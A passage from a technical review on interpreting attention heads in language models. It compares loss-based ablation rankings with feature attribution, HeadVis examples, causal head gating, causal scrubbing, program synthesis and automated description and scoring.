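The 90% figure is much less certain than this example. A head counted as single-purpose only if all ten features matched, which seems strict given that only about 80% of the features the team sampled at random were interpretable. But strictness is probably not the main reason for the result, because only 8 heads failed by just one or two features. Counting those 8 as single-purpose would still leave 85% of heads with several jobs.

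A more serious difficulty is deciding which features are related. All ten features for L5H10 respond to the topic of the text. The researchers classed this head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they acknowledged that it could have a single job, keeping track of context. The autoencoder also makes one job look like many, because each of its features can write in only one direction. Kissane's group found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token. A person can easily see that those features do the same job, but the features of other jobs may be harder to group.

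Kissane and colleagues' method can also err in the other direction, making a head with one prominent job and several minor ones look as if it had only one. Ten features is a small sample, and the size of a head's slice doesn't show how often the feature is active. They treat the method as good evidence that a head has several jobs, but weak evidence that it has only one.

It is also unclear in newer models what counts as a separate job. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that are relevant to several translation problems in more than one language. The paper suggests that these heads write something useful for all of these problems, which would count as one general job.

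Feature attribution can reveal jobs that a ranking by loss would place far down the list, because a job can have its own feature without having a large effect on the loss. It can also distinguish heads whose lists would look similar. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and both should help most in repeated text. Their features suggested that L5H1 specialises in longer repeated phrases, while L5H5 needs only one matching token. To test this, the researchers edited real examples of longer repetition so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token after the earlier match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's was still 0.43.

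But a feature shows only what the layer writes, not whether it improves the model's predictions. Autoencoders also miss part of the output. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's effect on the loss, depending on the layer. A ranking by loss uses the head's full output, so it can include jobs that the autoencoder never learned a feature for.

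### One job shared by several heads

A job may also be spread over several heads that each do other things as well, which researchers call attention superposition. Suppose four heads each add 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5. Removing all four would raise the loss by 1.43 nats, but removing one raises it by only 0.28. If each head also has another job, and removing the head raises the loss on that job's tokens by 1 nat, the shared job will be missing from the top of all four lists. This happens even without self-repair, since the remaining heads don't need to change what they do.

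Two groups have looked for this in real models by training a replacement for an attention layer out of simpler parts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature could use its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret, and more of them attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

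The same team found signs that jobs extend across layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. They describe all of this as preliminary and see only "moderate" support for the restricted version.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units that can each write in only one direction. They then counted how many of the original heads it took to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half of the units came from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. (The main text says that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads, which matches only the last of these groups.)

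Neither result proves that heads share hidden jobs. One of He's units predicts "you" when "you" followed the current token earlier in the text, and two heads in layer 5 contribute to it almost equally. Both are induction heads doing the same recognisable job, so ablating either could still reveal it. A job would be harder to find if it were unrecognisable in any single head and made sense only when a researcher looked at the heads together. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that such jobs exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

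A ranking by loss could help in the search. The replacement layers indicate which heads contribute to the same unit, so a researcher could ablate those heads together and look for tokens whose loss rises far more than when any one of them is ablated alone. As with testing for self-repair, comparing changes in logits rather than loss would be safer.

### Choosing examples by attention

Anthropic researchers built HeadVis to help people study attention heads through examples, much as lists of top examples help them study neurons. It finds text on which a head attends strongly to some token and shows where the attention goes. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *headvis* code, the tool ignores attention to or from the first token and draws examples from every tenth of the range, not only the highest. A researcher can also trace an attention score back to the features that caused it.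 Luger's group used the tool on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model.

Earlier work on how the model decides where to break a line had already identified one of these heads. It helps measure the width of the current line by attending from one newline to the previous one. In HeadVis, the researchers saw two more behaviours. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so they are probably not one behaviour on different tokens.

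A ranking by loss might well reveal the line-width job, because the loss should rise on newlines in text with a fixed width. The other two jobs would be harder to recognise, because this early head helps mainly by giving later layers a better representation of the year or word. If removing it weakens the model's representation of "776" as part of a year, the loss could rise on the next token or on one several sentences later. The list would show the tokens whose loss rose, but not the position where removing the head caused the rise. Ablating the head at one position at a time, as in the experiments on head 1.4, would help to match each affected token to that position.

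Even when examples make a head's behaviour obvious, they may not show its limits. The researchers assumed from their examples that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A ranked list is no better for finding such a limit, because a reader would have to notice that the years after 1986 were missing.

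**Rare uses.** Another head helps Haiku 3.5 with multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. None of its top examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. Instead, the researchers found it picking out relevant content in other settings, such as classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. Very different features trigger the head in these cases, but its key weights map several of them to similar vectors. The researchers' best guess is that in all these cases the head finds the content the model is about to repeat, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

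Loss could be a better guide than attention weights to the multiple-choice use. A head that turns a blind guess among four answers into near certainty lowers the loss on the answer by almost 1.39 nats, which is enough to place that token high in many rankings. Attention weights don't show this improvement, because they are the same whether the copied token is hard or easy to predict. But the corpus would need to contain enough multiple-choice questions, and a researcher who saw only those would miss the head's more general function.

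**A hidden rule.** The hardest case was a head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one sentence it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team people most associate him with. The researchers therefore suspected that the head looks for things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

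The head's weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns them into queries and keys, the similarity falls to −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero, so the head attends less to a country's own cities than to others.

Yet when Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, they often couldn't tell whether an example fitted the rule. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

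Ranking tokens by loss has the same weakness if the reader relies on a display of the most-attended tokens, because the token at a position may be unrelated to what the head reads there. Finding the rule required experiments with invented sentences and an analysis of the weights. However, these experiments show only where the head attends, not what the model gains from it. The tokens with the largest loss differences would be a natural place to look for that.

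The two kinds of list are now easy to compare for many open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, made with text from The Pile. If a head's two lists disagree, the examples that appear only in the attention list may be cases where the head attends without much effect, where self-repair hides what the head does, or where the effect appears on later tokens.

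### Adjusting all the heads at once

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, took a different approach that doesn't use examples. They gave every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output before the output projection. With the model's own weights fixed, they adjusted all the gates together to improve next-token prediction on a dataset for one task. The quantity they minimised was

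$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G)\;-\;\lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the correct response and $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate on head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second contains a clipped inverse of the sigmoid function, and it gently pushes every gate open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if $\lambda$ is negative. The researchers fitted the gates both ways and compared the results:

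| Gate when the push is towards open | Gate when the push is towards closed | Role of the head in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Facilitating |
| Closed | Closed | Interfering |
| Open | Closed | Irrelevant |

They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, common sense and mathematics, and fitted the gates ten times for each combination. On average, about a quarter of heads were facilitating for syntax and for common sense, and about half for mathematics. They confirmed the labels by switching heads off one after another. Removing facilitating heads made the correct response less likely, and removing interfering heads made it more likely.

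A head's role often changed from one fit to the next. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. But on syntax, no more than 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten fits. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% were. Nam and colleagues conclude that several sets of heads can each be enough for a task, and that what a head contributes depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting process.

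This makes gating useful for finding heads that single ablations miss. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task, so removing one hardly changes the loss. If the fitting process pushes gates closed, it can close either head's gate without harming performance, but not both. Which one stays open may vary between fits, so after ten fits both heads will probably have counted as facilitating at least once.

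The method can also separate parts of a task. In one variant, the researchers fitted the gates so that the model would no longer infer a task from examples in the prompt but would still follow written instructions. They used five simple word tasks for fitting and tested the result on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The reverse experiment separated the two abilities more cleanly, with accuracy falling to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples.

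Gating can't show what a head does within a task. It gives each head one score for a whole dataset, so two jobs that both help with mathematics will look like one, and a job that none of the datasets requires won't appear. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads matter but not why. Ranking tokens by loss doesn't require choosing a task first, and it shows which tokens became harder to predict. A researcher could combine the two methods by using the fitted gates to choose a group of heads that matter for a task, then ablating the whole group on ordinary text and ranking the tokens.

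## How can a description drawn from the tokens be tested?

People who read 20 striking tokens tend to find a pattern, whether or not there is one. Suppose a reader has 100 possible patterns in mind, each of which fits 20% of random tokens. Any one pattern has about a 1% chance of fitting nine or more of 20 random tokens. If the patterns are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The reader would then describe the head by a pattern that fits nearly half the list but would fit only about four of the next 20 tokens.

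A reader can stretch a vague description to fit almost any example. Luger and colleagues saw this risk with the head that helps Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions. Everything they looked at matched the same loose template, but the sample was small. They could have written a precise description, checked every example against it or had another model do so, and noticed the ones that didn't fit.

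### Fixing the rule in advance

The most basic test is to fix a rule and count how often it fits new text, including tokens where removing the head made no difference. Here is an invented result for a million new tokens:

| | Loss rose by more than 0.1 nats | Loss rose by less, or fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fits | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| Rule doesn't fit | 4,000 | 936,000 |

The rule fits 60% of the tokens where the head clearly helped and only about 5% of the others, which is good evidence that the pattern is real. But the head clearly helped on only 10% of the tokens that fit the rule. The description may leave out a condition for the head to help, or the model may have been able to predict many of the other 54,000 tokens without the head. Reading a sample of those tokens would help to tell which.

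A rule that uses only the text makes a stronger test than one that uses the head's behaviour. The rules that McDougall's and Gould's groups used to sort their examples check which tokens the head attends to, so applying them requires running the head first. Gould's 64 passages with numbered lists are closer to a prediction, because the researchers chose them for their text and then found that L12H0 mattered most in all of them.

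Descriptions based on one kind of prompt often fail this test. Earlier researchers had labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head after studying it on sentences about two people. When Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked 150 examples from The Pile for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

### Comparing the head with other heads

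Even if a rule holds up on new text, removing almost any head might raise the loss on the same tokens. Huang tested for this in a 2026 audit of GPT-2 small. The audit started from existing code that intervened after the output projection instead of before it. After Huang corrected this, five other heads seemed to matter most.

With the ablation corrected, Huang tested the model on a synthetic copying task. Each prompt had four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right answer was always the fourth word. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right. Small effects would barely show in its accuracy, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right word instead. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to test them.

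On the test prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 nats for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads produced as large an average drop, and neither did any of 1,000 draws from the same layers.

The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five heads from one half were bound to beat random heads on the other. This shows that the effect is repeatable, but not that the heads' function is copying.

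Huang therefore also measured the heads' effect on simple addition, which GPT-2 small always got wrong. Removing the five heads did 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to addition, but it still did about 0.27 nats of damage to addition. For random heads, the gap averaged 0.011 nats but varied so much that 7.8% of draws would match or exceed the gap for the chosen heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts, the chosen heads' gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The five heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

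The identity of the five heads also suggests general damage. Four are in the first two layers, and the five include neither of the layer 5 induction heads that Kissane's group studied. Adler's group found that one of the five, L1H3, writes information about position, which the model probably needs for most tasks. Zero ablation could also account for part of the effect.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, got much clearer results by making the same two comparisons. They listed word pairs for relations such as country and capital, then scored each head by how often its OV weights map the first word of a pair to the second. They zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 at once, and measured accuracy. These are some of the results for Pythia-12B:

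| Relation | Intact model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, intact | Other tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The heads for capitals pass both comparisons. The heads for comparatives, such as "bigger" from "big", matter for that relation but also for other tasks, so describing them only by the relation would be incomplete. These results are for groups of heads, so they don't show that any single head performs either function.

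The random heads should come from the same layers, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also removes every head in those layers to set an upper limit. In a small model that had learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text, zeroing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer had no effect.

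For a ranking of tokens, the same comparison with other heads needs only loss differences that the program has already computed. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 0.30 nats on new tokens that fit the description and by 0.04 on the rest, while removing the average head in its layer raises it by 0.05 and 0.03. The gap is 0.26 nats for this head and 0.02 for the average head, so this head has an extra effect of 0.24 nats on the described tokens. If other heads showed the same gap, the description would probably be about tokens whose loss rises easily when any head is removed.

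### Keeping only the described behaviour

These comparisons show where a head matters but not how it works, because different mechanisms can produce the same list of tokens. McDougall's group tested the mechanism of L10H7 by removing everything it does except copy suppression. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, generalizes this test. The researcher hypothesizes which inputs each part of the computation depends on, then replaces all the others with their values on a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

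Researchers tried this on two induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer attention-only model. They looked only at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. The model's average loss there was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when both heads ran on a different text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed:

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

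They started with the usual account of induction. The query depends only on the current token, the key only on what the previous-token head wrote about the token before, and the value only on the attended token itself. They tested these claims separately and together, then loosened the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
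| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from a different text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads also run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, for the queries, three of those heads count as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

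The usual account closed only 35% of the gap. It was nearly right about what the heads copy, but it left out much of what determines where they attend. The researchers suspected that the heads respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens match an earlier passage, and allowing for this raised the score from 62% to 76%. Kissane's group later found that L5H1 in GPT-2 small also responds more strongly to longer matches.

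A list of tokens would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the top of the ranking will contain repeated text whether the head matches one token or three, so the description "predicts what followed last time" will seem to fit either way.

A hypothesis that allows every input to matter would always score 100%, so a high score alone doesn't make a good explanation. The version that scored 91% leaves four first-layer heads unexplained. The last version scored slightly lower but describes what three of those heads contribute. These three mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which gives much the same result as attending to the token itself.

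Causal scrubbing is also a very demanding standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their computations easier to trace. Even the explanations of these models were not fully faithful by this standard, and the researchers validated them with mean ablation instead. Satisfying just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing mean ablation. A low score could therefore come partly from inserting activations from unrelated text, as with resample ablation.

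### Replacing the head with a program

If a description is precise enough to run as code, researchers can put the code in the head's place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of a head's attention weights and had it write Python functions to predict those weights from the text alone. They compared the predicted weights $\hat A$ with the real weights $A$ by their overlap:

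$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

On simple children's stories, the best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. (An appendix gives lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%.) For over 95% of heads in GPT-2 small and nearly all in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. This is partly because the researchers could choose from hundreds of programs, but it suggests testing any description by checking whether another head's description fits just as well.

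Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs computing the attention weights for some heads, starting with the heads the programs fit best. The heads' OV circuits stayed in place, so this tests only a description of where a head attends. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 16%, which is a rise in loss of about 0.15 nats per token. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity more than tenfold before 10% of the heads had been replaced.

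Deleting the heads was a much tougher comparison. In GPT-2 small and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than zeroing the same heads. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed. On question-answering tests, accuracy was nearly the same either way until about half of the heads in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama were replaced or zeroed. For the heads removed before a difference appeared, the tests provide no evidence that the programs capture anything useful.

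Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced in TinyLlama mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. Such heads are easy to imitate. Suppose a head attends entirely to the first token at 95% of positions and does something useful at the other 5%. A program that always attends to the first token would have an overlap of 90% with the head but miss everything useful the head does.

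The tokens whose loss rises most when the head is removed would make a better test, since they are where the head matters. If ablating the head raises the loss on new tokens of the described kind by 1 nat, and replacing it with a program raises the loss by only 0.2, the program preserves 80% of the head's effect on those tokens. Hayes and colleagues report perplexity and accuracy over whole datasets, so their results don't show how much of the effect a program preserves on these tokens.

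### Can a language model do the reading?

No published study seems to have automated the loss-based procedure by having a language model describe a head from the tokens whose loss rises most when the head is removed, and then testing the description separately. Language models have described many thousands of neurons from the examples that activate them most strongly, but work on heads is much rarer. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists only two studies that used language models to describe attention heads, and neither used the loss.

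*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) comes fairly close to this method, because it also starts from an effect of the head. The researchers chose a neuron that promotes a particular next token, found prompts that strongly activated it, and identified the heads responsible. GPT-4 then described when each head is active and used the description to classify new prompts.

For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, Elhelo and Geva picked the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most and listed the five tokens that the circuit raises most in response to each. GPT-4o found a pattern in the lists for 62% of the 2,224 heads. People who checked its answers found it was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. The method requires no text, but it can't show when the model uses the head. Because the lists contain only tokens that a head raises, they would also miss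 the main job of a head like L10H7.

More recently, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied why a head attends where it does. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they isolated signals, the parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. A language model described each signal from the contexts where it was strongest, and a judge model checked the description against a mixture of strong and random contexts. The description fitted the strong contexts significantly more often than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. All the signals came from sentences about two people, and passing the test means only that the description is better than chance.

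*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically describes the main directions in each head's weights in a similar way, and finds that one head can have several interpretations. Describing each direction separately avoids giving a single description to a head with several functions.

Automatic descriptions can also be too narrow. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page shows output from OpenAI's tool for describing heads from their attention. For the sentence "I love my iPhone more than my Android", the tool's description is that the head attends from "Android" to "iPhone". That only restates the example, so there is no rule to test on other text.

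Haklay and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.1 design its own experiments on heads whose roles researchers had already published. It made about 14 tool calls per component, but its descriptions matched the published ones only about as well as those from a single pass over a fixed set of results. When asked, Claude could also list the heads in GPT-2 small that handle sentences about two people and describe what each one does, so it had memorized some of the published answers. But its accuracy fell when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

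An automated version of the loss-based method therefore needs testing on heads that nobody has written about. L10H7 would be a poor choice, since descriptions of it have been online since 2022.

Haklay's group also proposed a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK or OV weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers used this to score groups of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the two-name sentences, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test can check whether two heads should have the same description, but not whether that description is right.

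### Can a language model do the scoring?

Researchers usually score automatic descriptions with a second language model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the common methods. In "detection", the scorer reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides which individual tokens do, and in "simulation" it predicts how active the feature is on each token. The paper reports that most of the variation in scores comes from how researchers set up this process.

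A scorer can also do well for the wrong reason. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for features in GPT-2 small. In these tests, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked. Passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, and the others had 1.9. A rule based on the number of marks in the inactive passages, without the description, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the description.

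Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On passages without these clues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. So the scorer did use the descriptions, even though the scores on the stored tests are weak evidence of their quality.

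In a test based on loss differences, a scorer could often pick out the head's tokens without using the description, by choosing the less predictable ones. The comparison tokens should therefore have a similar loss in the clean run, and ideally come from the top of another head's ranking. Swapping the two heads' descriptions would then show whether the scorer is using them.

Heads may also be harder for a language model to judge than neurons, because the relevant text can be far away. He and colleagues found that automated scores for their small attention units were about as good as those for autoencoder features. Both sets of scores fell in deeper layers. They suggest the deeper units may do several jobs, or the scoring may handle long-range dependencies badly. Giving the scorer the most-attended passages as well as the nearby text would help distinguish between these explanations.
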